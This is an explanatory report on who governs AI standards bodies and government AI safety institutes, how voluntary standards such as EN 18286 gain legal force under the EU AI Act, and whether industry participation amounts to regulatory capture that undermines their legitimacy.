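# AI standards bodies and safety institutes: who governs them, and does industry control undermine their legitimacy?

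## What are AI standards bodies and safety institutes, and what power do they have?

AI standards bodies are organisations that write technical rules for how companies should assess an AI system's risks, keep records about it or test it before release. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and develop testing methods. Both matter more than they did a few years ago because lawmakers have written AI laws in general terms and left much of the detail to unelected specialists, some of whom work for AI companies.

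A standard is a published technical document that describes how to make a product, run a process or carry out a test. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Many AI standards cover how a company organises its work rather than anything an inspector could measure, so they leave a good deal of room for judgement. A typical example is EN 18286, the first standard that Europe's standards organisations published to support the EU's AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for a quality management system, which means the procedures, responsibilities and records a company uses to keep control over the AI systems it provides.

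### Four kinds of body

The oldest kind is the formal standards body, which governments or treaties recognise as a writer of standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has one member per country, the national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France. ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, run a joint committee on AI called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. That committee wrote ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how organisations should manage their use and development of AI.

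JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards for the AI Act. *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation from the committee's secretariat circulated as a Council of the EU document, lists large and small businesses, researchers, consumer groups and other non-governmental organisations from more than 20 countries as participants. They agree on the content together, and the national bodies then vote on it.

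Government institutes are newer. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to a NIST staff presentation (2025). In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

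According to the center's mission statement, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for capabilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also works with other NIST staff to help industry write voluntary standards, and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. None of these tasks includes deciding whether a company may release a model.

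Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has no such power either. In October 2026, its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* set out the practices the institute considers most urgent for developers of the most advanced models, and added that the institute was not seeking to make any of them mandatory. The European Union's AI Office has more authority. According to *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site from about 2024, the office does similar technical work but is also a regulator that can demand information from model providers and impose sanctions under the AI Act.

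AI companies have also founded their own organisations. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The non-profit publishes technical reports on safety practices and gives its members a way to share information about risks. It has no authority over non-members.

The fourth kind, the self-regulatory organisation, does not yet exist for AI. An industry funds and partly runs such a body, which makes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a public regulator. FINRA, which covers American stockbrokers, is an example. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* that OpenAI confirmed the joint project on 15 September 2026. The article describes FINRA as the model.

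Later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the plan, that the three companies meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by early 2027. It is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, summarised follow-up reports that the body would write rules for testing models before launch, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. How it would enforce them was still open. Under this plan, it would lack the public regulator that usually oversees a self-regulatory organisation.

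| Kind of body | Legal form | Who decides | Who pays | Force of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal standards body (SC 42, JTC 21) | Committee of private non-profit associations that governments recognise | National standards bodies, through the experts they appoint | Members' fees, sales of standards, the experts' employers, some public grants | Voluntary; in the EU, presumption of conformity once the Commission cites the standard |
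| Government institute (US centre, UK AI Security Institute) | Part of a government department or agency | Officials, under ministers or a cabinet secretary | Mainly taxpayers | Test results and advice; no power to block a release |
| Company-founded organisation (Frontier Model Forum) | Private non-profit | Member companies | Member companies | None of its own |
| Proposed self-regulatory organisation (Standards Authority for Frontier AI) | Private body, still at the planning stage | Open; Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lead the planning | In bodies of this kind, usually the member firms | Open |

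### How a voluntary document gains force

The last column of the table understates the power these documents can have. A standard with no legal force when it is published can gain it later, and the organisation that wrote it may have no say.

A standard gains legal force most directly when a law adopts it as a requirement. Many American states and cities have done this with the National Electrical Code, which a private association writes, so an electrician there who departs from the code breaks the law. Other laws only require companies to take standards into account. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework describing how they incorporate national standards, international standards and practices the industry agrees on. A report by a company-founded organisation could plausibly count as one of these industry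 practices, which would give it some legal weight that its writers could not give it themselves.

The EU uses a mechanism between the two, the presumption of conformity. EU product laws state what a product must achieve, and harmonised standards describe a way to achieve it. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested to support such a law. The Commission described the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. The Commission asks one of the recognised European organisations to develop the standard, reviews the result and, if the assessment is positive, publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

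From then on, authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. An authority that doubts the product can still act, but it bears the burden of proving what is wrong. A company may use another method, but it must then demonstrate that the method satisfies the law. This may be a real choice for a large firm with a legal department, but it often isn't for a small one. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, observed in a September 2025 letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that following the harmonised standards can in practice be the only way to demonstrate compliance. She also cites a 2024 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice that such standards form part of EU law, although private organisations write them.

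Standards also gain force without legislation. A public hospital buying diagnostic software can require bidders to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Private customers do the same through contracts. The payment card industry has spread its data security standard to shops around the world by requiring merchants who accept cards to follow it. Insurers can refuse cover or charge more when a client ignores a recognised standard. Fire insurers had a similar interest in electrical safety and helped fund the American testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s.

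Standards can also gain force through the courts. When somebody sues a company for negligence, the judge or jury asks whether the company took reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence of what careful companies do. That evidence isn't conclusive, because a whole industry can be less careful than it should be. An American appeals court reasoned this way in the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, when it held the owners of two tugboats liable for sending them out without working radios, even though few tug owners supplied them at the time. A developer therefore strengthens its defense by following an AI standard and weakens it by ignoring one, but the industry's own standard doesn't settle whether the developer took reasonable care.

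### From the AI Act to a company's risk file

Risk management under the AI Act shows how much a standards committee can decide. Under Article 9, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, a use the Act classes as high-risk, must run a risk management system. It must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and ensure that any remaining risk is acceptable. One such risk is that the software ranks women or older applicants too low. The article does not specify how large a difference in error rates between groups would be acceptable, or how the company should measure it.

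The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 for standards to fill gaps of this sort, and JTC 21 became responsible for drafting them. According to Finland's national standards body, SFS (2026), the draft on risk management, prEN 18228, covers terminology, principles and a process by which a provider identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them and monitors whether the controls work. According to the German national body's catalogue entry, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", which matters a great deal for the job-ranking company.

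The legislature therefore leaves the committee to decide how much unfairness is tolerable, and the committee leaves that decision to the company. The committee's draft sets out a process in which the company would write down a limit and its reasons, test the software against the limit and keep the results. This design is defensible because the same document has to cover recruitment software, credit scoring and exam marking, and no single limit would suit all of them.

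The draft is not yet final. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which follows the committee's work, reported in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) that JTC 21 finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before any public consultation. The May 2026 text, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to the national bodies for comment, and each ran its own consultation. The Finnish consultation closed in July. The German one ran until 11 November, and DIN sold copies of the draft from €173.40. The standards seller iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date in its catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management* (2026). The Commission would then have to review the standard and cite it before anyone could rely on the presumption.

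One AI standard has already completed the full process. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the standard on quality management, on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The Estonian standards organisation EVS describes the standard as a clearer route to showing conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. A company that follows EN 18286 is presumed to comply with the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers, but not with the risk management requirements in Article 9.

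Delays at this private committee have also affected the law itself, by helping to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline of April 2025. It gives the extended deadline as August 2025, whereas JTC 21's own slides give August 2026; most of the standards missed both. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. In July, partly because the standards were missing, the EU adopted an amending law, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Rules for uses such as recruitment now apply from December 2027, and rules for AI inside products such as machinery from August 2028. The delay need not have been deliberate, and committee members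 had described the work as technically complex and the first of its kind.

By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Gemini. It points companies to a code of practice instead. European Parliament Research notes that following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

### Private bodies with public work, and the reverse

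"Quasi-governmental" is a loose word for organisations on the border between state and market. In one sense it covers private bodies that do public work, such as JTC 21. Its members are not officials, but the European Ombudsman pointed out that their task includes broader discretionary choices, as well as technical ones, about how companies design and use high-risk systems. The Commission keeps some control. Its AI Office takes part in the working groups, and the Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if the standards are deficient.

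The word also fits public bodies that cannot do their work without access, staff or money from the companies they examine. The FDA, the American drug regulator, for example, gets close to half of its budget from manufacturers' fees. AI safety institutes are mainly publicly funded, but staff and access to models are scarce.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls the AI Security Institute's work invaluable and says that voluntary cooperation and access to talent have made it possible. But the committee says voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, learn of an incident, or get a company to act when the two disagree about safety. The American centre also works through voluntary agreements, and NIST describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the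 federal government.

Staffing is a related difficulty, because the institutes compete for engineers with companies that can pay far more. The British institute hired leading researchers from large AI companies and opened an office in San Francisco to be near more of them, according to *AI Safety Institutes*. An institute could hardly test a frontier model without such people, but they know the companies from the inside and may one day want to go back.

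The four kinds of body also draw on one another's work. The AI Security Institute hopes that the practices it develops with companies could later inform formal technical standards. In the United States, the centre at NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on draft guidance about measuring how much an AI system helps a person to do something they could not do alone. A method can start as one laboratory's practice, pass through an institute's guidance into a formal standard, and later be used as evidence in court. A company that helps to shape the method early may therefore influence the standard without having a vote on it.

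Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers the rules that govern it away from the public interest and towards its own. A conflict of interest occurs when a person or body making a decision for others has a private stake that could bias the decision. An engineer who helps write the test that her employer's product must pass has a conflict of interest even if she writes a good test.

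## What would make an unelected standard-setter legitimate?

A body is legitimate if people have good reason to accept its decisions, including those that go against them. For a committee that nobody elected, this depends only partly on conflicts of interest.

### Three grounds of legitimacy

Much of the theory comes from research on the European Union, whose critics have long complained that remote officials make its rules. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, distinguishes two grounds for legitimacy. The first is participation, or "government by the people", which depends on institutions, above all elections, that make rulers respond to what the governed want. The second is results, or "government for the people", which depends on policies that solve common problems. Scharpf does not think success on one ground can fully make up for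 failure on the other.

In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2010) added a third ground for legitimacy, which concerns how the public's demands become policy. She calls it throughput legitimacy, though legitimacy by procedure is a plainer name. It depends on whether the process is efficient and transparent, whether decision-makers answer for their decisions, and whether organised groups outside government get a hearing. *Legitimacy of ICT Standardization*, a book chapter on standards for information and communication technology, adopts her framework as the most relevant for that field.

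A standards committee's legitimacy depends on who participates, how it makes decisions and whether its standards work. Giving a consumer group a vote improves participation, publishing a draft with reasons for rejecting comments improves procedure, and a fall in injuries is evidence of good results. Careful procedure can't make up for a standard's failure to work, and secrecy can discredit even an effective standard.

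An unelected body can also gain legitimacy from an elected one. Scharpf points out that central banks and regulatory agencies make policy without being elected, but legislation sets their purposes and legislators can change it. By the same reasoning, a standards committee is more legitimate if the law states clearly what it should achieve and a public authority can replace a bad standard. The AI Act meets the second condition better than the first, because the Commission can write its own specifications.

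*Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy* (Scharpf, 2007) distinguishes normative legitimacy, which is whether a body deserves acceptance, from empirical legitimacy, which is whether people do accept it. The two can easily diverge in standard-setting. Most job applicants have never heard of JTC 21, so their silence about its work is not consent. A company may follow a standard only because a customer demands the certificate.

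Scharpf also argues that policies need more justification when more is at stake. A policy that interferes with people's life, liberty or property, or with their deeply held values, needs stronger grounds than one that leaves almost everyone better off. But Werle and Iversen, in *Promoting Legitimacy in Technical Standardization*, argue that even voluntary standards, which merely help companies coordinate, need some democratic legitimacy. They also think the debate about standards focuses too much on participation.

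### The WTO's six principles

The nearest thing to an international agreement on how to write standards comes from trade law. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade obliges governments to use international standards as a basis for regulation, though Wijkström and McDaniels (2013), in *International Standards and the WTO TBT Agreement*, note that it leaves them some choice about which standard to use and how. To settle what makes a standard international, the WTO committee in charge of the treaty agreed on six principles in November 2000. Weiss (2016) concludes that the process behind a standard matters rather than the name of the body that wrote it.

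The committee did not use Scharpf's or Schmidt's terms, but its principles fit them fairly well.

| Principle | What it requires of a standards body | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish work programmes, drafts and results, and leave time for written comments | Procedure |
| Openness | Admit the relevant bodies of all WTO members without discrimination | Participation |
| Impartiality and consensus | Favour no particular supplier, country or region, and try to reconcile opposing views | Procedure |
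| Effectiveness and relevance | Meet regulatory and market needs, and keep up with science and technology | Results |
| Coherence | Avoid duplicating the work of other international bodies | Results |
| Development dimension | Help developing countries to take part | Participation |

These are principles for trade between countries, which limits how much they can contribute to legitimacy. Openness means that Kenya's standards body can join on the same terms as Germany's, even if both delegations consist entirely of company employees. The impartiality principle guards against favouring one supplier, but an entire industry could write a standard in its own favour and still follow most of the principles.

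Even the aim of including poorer countries is far from being met. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) lists them, along with small firms and Indigenous communities, as under-represented in standard-setting, and recommends dedicated funding to bring these groups in. The International Trade Centre's *International standards* accepts that a group of companies may skip the principles when writing a standard for its own narrow needs, but not when broad interests are involved.

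### The case for industry participation

One argument for giving companies a large role is that their engineers know how the systems fail, which measurements are practical and what a requirement would cost, and regulators often don't. *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, criticised the make-up of JTC 21. The Commission replied that industry's majority was "a functional feature" of highly technical standards.

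Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested part of this claim in a related setting. They gathered 2,664 comments that companies, universities, campaigners and others sent to US federal agencies in 40 consultations on AI, and extracted the sources each one cited. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than the other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and law.

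Companies thus seem to have no advantage in published evidence. However, much of what a developer knows, such as how often its product fails for customers, is unpublished, so a count of citations misses it. The study is compatible with the narrower claim that companies know things nobody else can know, but it gives less reason to think that they volunteer this information.

Companies also have to apply the rules. The people who will implement a requirement are good at spotting ambiguous definitions and tests that no laboratory can run, and a company that helped write a standard is more likely to follow it willingly.

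Supporters add that standards are voluntary. A company may ignore a standard it dislikes, but not a law, so the committee's authority rests on the consent of those who use its work.

Finally, consensus limits what any single firm can do. ISO defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on important points from any important group of interested parties. This doesn't require unanimity, but a company can't simply outvote its rivals. Companies often want different things. A large cloud provider may accept expensive documentation that a start-up would resist, and a bank that buys AI systems wants more information than the seller prefers to give.

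Moving the work to a government agency would not remove these pressures. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, says that many special interests besides the AI industry would try to influence such a regulator.

### The case against

That argument is weakest where it treats the standards as voluntary, since a company that forgoes the presumption of conformity takes on cost and legal risk. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) predicted this at the start of the legislative process and concluded that standardisation was "arguably where the real rule-making in the Draft AI Act will occur". The argument also relies only on the consent of companies, although a job applicant cannot opt out of the standard that a recruiter's software follows.

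Requiring consensus restrains a single firm better than it restrains an industry, because even fierce competitors share an interest in rules that are cheap to follow and hard to enforce. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many stakeholders "prefer standards that focus on best practice rather than enforceable requirements". A consensus rule helps them because sustained opposition can keep a strict requirement out of a standard, which leaves each company to decide for itself. A multinational can also join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch, so apparent agreement among several countries may count the same company several times.

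Another objection is that setting standards involves value judgments as well as technical ones. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe many of the choices in AI regulation as "deeply value-laden" and see a democratic deficit in leaving them to industry. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, so the objection also comes from within the industry.) They would still let government-licensed private firms do much of the regulating, but elected governments would set the objectives. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) makes a similar point about the Act's risk rules. Deciding how much risk is acceptable means deciding how much danger a society will bear for the sake of useful systems. Engineers can estimate the danger, but their training gives them no special authority over how much of it other people should accept.

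The people who bear the risk are mostly absent from the committees. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that JTC 21 is open to academics and civil society, but few take part, often because they lack money or don't know about it. Employers pay their engineers to attend years of meetings, while charities have to find the money for a salary. The problem can get worse when a European committee adopts an ISO/IEC text. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that experts worldwide write those texts, which further dilutes the voice of Europe's weaker groups.

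The same paper describes how standards bodies have kept questions of ethics and fundamental rights to technical reports that contain no requirements, because many people doubt that the bodies have the democratic standing to decide them. That restraint is understandable, but it leaves companies to answer these questions themselves.

None of this justifies excluding companies. Their knowledge gives them a strong claim to be heard but a much weaker claim to decide, particularly on questions that knowledge does not settle.

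### When participation becomes control

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He listed four things the state can do for an industry that no company can do for itself: provide subsidies, keep out new competitors, act against substitute products, and fix prices.

One of Stigler's examples looks like a technical rule. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railways. Stigler compared the states and found that weight limits tended to be stricter where railway journeys were shorter, since trucks competed best over short distances. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Limits were looser where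 farmers owned many trucks. They were also looser where the roads were better, which a wish to protect the roads would also explain.

Stigler's article became the standard reference for regulatory capture, although he never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. His critics mostly object to the words "as a rule". One, in a reply ProMarket published for the article's fiftieth anniversary, argues that regulators' beliefs about what will do good nearly always matter a great deal, and that scholars should study whose information regulators find credible. If this is right, a company can steer a committee without buying anyone's support, by being the source of information that the members trust.

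Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to Stigler's standard of proof for capture. Stigler inferred a rule's purpose from who gained by it, but a company can gain by accident, or from a rule that also serves the public. Under their definition, capture requires a consistent or repeated shift that the industry itself intends and brings about. Anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest was, in terms that others could show to be wrong, and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry. They should also show that the industry deliberately acted to cause this shift, and that its actions explain an appreciable part of it.

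Very little of the evidence offered for regulatory capture proves it. Carpenter and Moss cite an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected it to adopt the railways' view as it grew older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission, but it proves only that a lawyer with a stake in the outcome predicted they would.

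They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a wholly new policy and agency. Under weak capture, the industry has reduced the benefits of regulation, but the public still gains on balance. They suspect that weak capture is common. Finding some industry bias in AI standards would therefore be a reason to repair the process, but would not by itself show that Europe should do without the standards.

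Capture can produce rules that keep competitors out, which was Stigler's concern, or it can weaken rules that protect the public, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Both could happen in AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the sector is especially vulnerable because the technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. If that continues, weak rules are the more likely danger.

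Accusations of capture also warrant some scepticism. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, examined 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration and found that groups were more likely to call the process captured when they had not got the outcome they wanted.

Theories of capture mostly concern public agencies. The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied private rule-makers, and summarised their findings in The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011). They surveyed more than 2,000 firms and held over 200 interviews about ISO, the IEC and the board that writes international accounting standards. Success depended on learning early what was on the agenda and then presenting a common position, not on a country's economic power. European interests therefore tended to prevail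 in product standards, where national and regional bodies pass on information and agree on a position. In financial rules, American institutions were better at this, so American interests tended to prevail.

Büthe and Mattli compared businesses in different countries, so their results don't directly show how consumers or workers fare against companies. The mechanism they describe is still discouraging for consumers and workers. Rejected job applicants, for example, get no early notice of a committee's agenda and have no organisation to represent them. American farmers who owned trucks did have one, and Stigler's figures suggest that it helped.

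### What evidence can show control

Industry participation has become control when a committee could not realistically adopt a rule that the industry as a whole opposes. Researchers cannot observe this directly, so they have to rely on signs, some of which are much more reliable than others.

Committee seats are the easiest measure of industry influence to count. If company employees hold a large majority, the industry could dominate, but sorting members by employer can mislead. A consultant may represent an undisclosed client, and an engineer at a hospital that buys AI systems also works for an organisation with a commercial stake, though not the same one as a developer's. Votes matter more than attendance, and in CEN and ISO national bodies hold the votes.

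The share of drafting work is often a better measure of influence, because a few committee members write the text and most react to it. One can measure that share by counting who edits a document, who submits proposals and whose wording survives. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a standard often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it, and the other participants then argue about that company's text.

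Control of the agenda is harder to see, because its main effect may be to keep work on a standard from starting. The evidence is in who proposes new projects, who chairs the meetings, and which topics the committee drops or moves into a document that sets no requirements.

Funding dependence is about what would happen to a body if the money stopped. A body with 200 small contributors can risk annoying one of them, but one that gets most of its budget from three companies probably can't, even if they never make a threat. Free computing power or access to unreleased models can create the same dependence without appearing in the accounts.

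All of these signs show only that the industry had an opportunity to influence outcomes. Only a shift in outcomes shows that the industry used it, and measuring a shift requires a baseline. Carpenter, in ProMarket, suggests using the statute as the baseline and comparing what the legislature enacted with what the process produced. For the AI Act, this works well where the text is precise but badly for a word like "acceptable", where the committee has the most freedom. In those cases, a researcher can compare successive drafts and trace each weakened clause to the comment that prompted it, provided the committee's papers are available.

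A standards body may fall short on legitimacy even if industry control has not changed any outcome. People affected by a standard have some complaint if they had no say in it, even when the standard turns out well. Their complaint is smaller than that of people harmed by a bad standard.

### A plug and a fairness threshold

Suppose that manufacturers hold every seat on a committee that fixes the length and spacing of the pins on a plug. Many different sizes would work equally well. Users mainly need everyone to choose the same one, and the manufacturers need that too, because a plug that fits no socket doesn't sell. They may quarrel over whose existing design wins, but this is a quarrel about their own money. If they get it wrong, customers notice within seconds. By all the tests of seats and drafting the industry controls this committee, and it hardly matters. (It would matter more if one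 of them held a patent on the chosen shape, or if the committee were deciding whether sockets need shutters to protect children.)

Suppose the same kind of committee sets a limit on unfairness in recruitment software. 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs, and 200 people in each group are well qualified. The software shortlists 180 men, of whom 160 are well qualified, and 150 women, of whom 130 are well qualified.

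One way to measure fairness is to compare the shares of men and women who get through. Here 36% of men and 30% of women do, so the women's rate is 83% of the men's. That would satisfy the "four-fifths" rule of thumb that American agencies adopted in 1978, under which a ratio below 80% is a warning sign. Another way is to compare how often the software wrongly rejects well-qualified men and women. It rejects 20% of the qualified men and 35% of the qualified women, a gap of 15 percentage points. The software would pass if the committee limited this gap to 20 points, but fail if the limit were 5. To meet the 5-point limit, the company would have to shortlist 20 more qualified women if the men's results stayed the same.

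The committee can't determine the right limit by measurement. A looser limit saves the developer money, while a stricter one gives 20 women a chance at a job. Of these two groups, only the developers are represented on the committee. A mistake in the limit, unlike one in the plug, won't become obvious on its own, because a rejected applicant sees only her own rejection.

*Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (2025) recommends choosing measures and acceptable thresholds for each context. If the standard sets none, as in the draft on risk management, the developer chooses them.

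A numerical limit would not solve every problem either. The company could also reach the 5-point limit by rejecting another 20 qualified men, which would help no women. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) identifies this weakness in the Act, which treats a system that meets the specification as compliant regardless of how the adjustment affected its overall performance. *It's complicated* (2025) warns that standards for algorithmic fairness can create a false sense of safety.

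Scharpf's principle explains the difference between the two committees. The plug standard harms almost nobody's important interests, so it can be legitimate on its results alone. The fairness limit distributes chances of employment, so it also needs participation and procedure. Karen Yeung and Patricia Shaw, who have taken part in the European work on AI standards, propose roughly this division, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The standards bodies would keep the standards that make products work together or provide minimum health and safety protection. The Commission would preside over a more open process for standards that set providers' interests against other people's or attract serious political disagreement.

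Sorting standards is difficult because one document often contains both kinds of decision. A standard on bias has to define an error rate, which is a job for statisticians, but it may also say how large a gap is tolerable, which is not a statistical question. Yeung and Shaw themselves call for more work on the criteria for sorting standards into the two tracks. It may be easier to divide the decisions within a standard. A public authority could set the limit, or the procedure for setting it, and leave the committee to write the method of measurement.

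## Who votes and who pays in the formal standards bodies?

In most formal standards bodies, countries vote through their national standards bodies, and companies have no vote. But company employees write much of the text, and their employers pay for their time, so the voting rules explain only part of a company's influence.

### Members, boards and working groups

ISO and the IEC have much the same structure. In each, a General Assembly of national members is the highest authority, a smaller board governs between its meetings, and a technical board oversees the committees. Every full member has one vote, whatever its size. The IEC (2026) counted 89 member countries in its performance report for 2025, including associate members with limited voting rights.

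CEN and CENELEC are legally separate but share a management centre and most of their rules. Under their current rules for technical work (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), each organisation has a Technical Board with one permanent delegate per member. Each board creates and dissolves committees, appoints their chairs, approves new projects and decides whether to accept requests from the European Commission. Commission officials, trade unions and consumer groups may observe its general sessions, but it also holds members-only sessions.

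A joint committee such as JTC 21 consists of one delegation per country. One national body provides the secretariat, which runs the timetable and nominates the chair. Neither the chair nor the secretary may vote, and both must set aside their national point of view. The chair still has some power, because they judge whether the committee has reached consensus and whether a draft is ready for a vote. If the members can't reach consensus, a majority can decide.

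Working groups, one level lower, write the standards, each under a convenor. National bodies appoint the groups' experts, who serve "in a personal capacity". Under the rules, these experts should know their country's position, so that the members are less likely to reject the draft later. An engineer at a software company can therefore write part of a standard without formally representing her country or her employer.

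National standards bodies also differ considerably in who runs them and who takes part. CEN's *2025 Report to the European Commission* describes Luxembourg's as a public administration, while a minister appoints the board of Ireland's. In Spain, corporate members that represent whole sectors hold most of the board seats. Estonia's body reported no consumer, environmental or social representatives at policy level. Bulgaria's body invited the country's best-known consumer organisation to join, but the organisation declined because it lacked the money.

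Each member must send a delegation with a national view that takes account of all the interests the work affects. How well it does so depends on who sits on the national committee. Luxembourg's AI committee has 28 delegates, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) presents it as a platform for the country's "market players".

### How EN 18286 became a standard

EN 18286, the quality management standard for the AI Act, took a little over three years from request to adoption. The Commission requested it in May 2023, and the members approved the project in October 2024, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. A company can't propose a European standard itself, but it can ask its national body to propose one or work through a European trade association, which may submit a proposal directly. At least five members must then commit to taking part.

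Before writing a new standard, CEN and CENELEC have to consider whether an international one would suffice. The December edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard on managing AI, does not cover all the Act's quality management requirements, so JTC 21 wrote its own standard.

The committee's working group 2 drafted the standard. Company employees have the most influence at this stage because they can supply the first version of a clause, propose changes to other people's clauses and argue against a requirement before any country has voted. Small drafting choices matter. For example, the October 2025 draft, which iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces in part, put its procedures for consulting people about fundamental rights in an "informative" annex, which offers guidance but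 contains no requirements.

The European Commission follows this work closely but has no vote. In its reply to the European Ombudsman, it said that seven of its officials were observers in JTC 21 and took no part in drafting. They do give advice, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed and commented on all the AI Act drafts. Experts have good reason to listen, since the Commission can refuse to cite a standard. ETUC reports that the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite of the cybersecurity draft after the Commission found that it did not meet the requirements for citation.

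On 14 October 2025 the working group agreed unanimously on the text of EN 18286, according to the November edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The public enquiry ran from 30 October to 22 January. In an enquiry, anyone in a member country can comment through the national body, even if they don't belong to it. The national body's committee on the subject then decides which comments to forward and how the country should vote.

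After the enquiry, JTC 21 must decide how to handle each comment, and it can ask the working group to analyse them. The same engineer can therefore help draft a text, sit on the national committee that comments on it, and join the experts who answer the comments.

People outside the system have less time and fewer chances to comment. In Germany, the public could comment from 20 February to 20 April, after the European enquiry had closed, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The formal vote had probably opened by mid-April, since such votes last eight weeks and iTeh Standards lists this one as closing on 11 June. The last German comments could therefore have influenced DIN's vote, but probably not the wording.

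In the formal vote, members can only accept or reject the final text, without conditions, and a member that votes against it must give reasons. The catalogue entry for EN 18286 does not include a vote count. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard in July 2026. Every member then had to issue it unchanged as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards.

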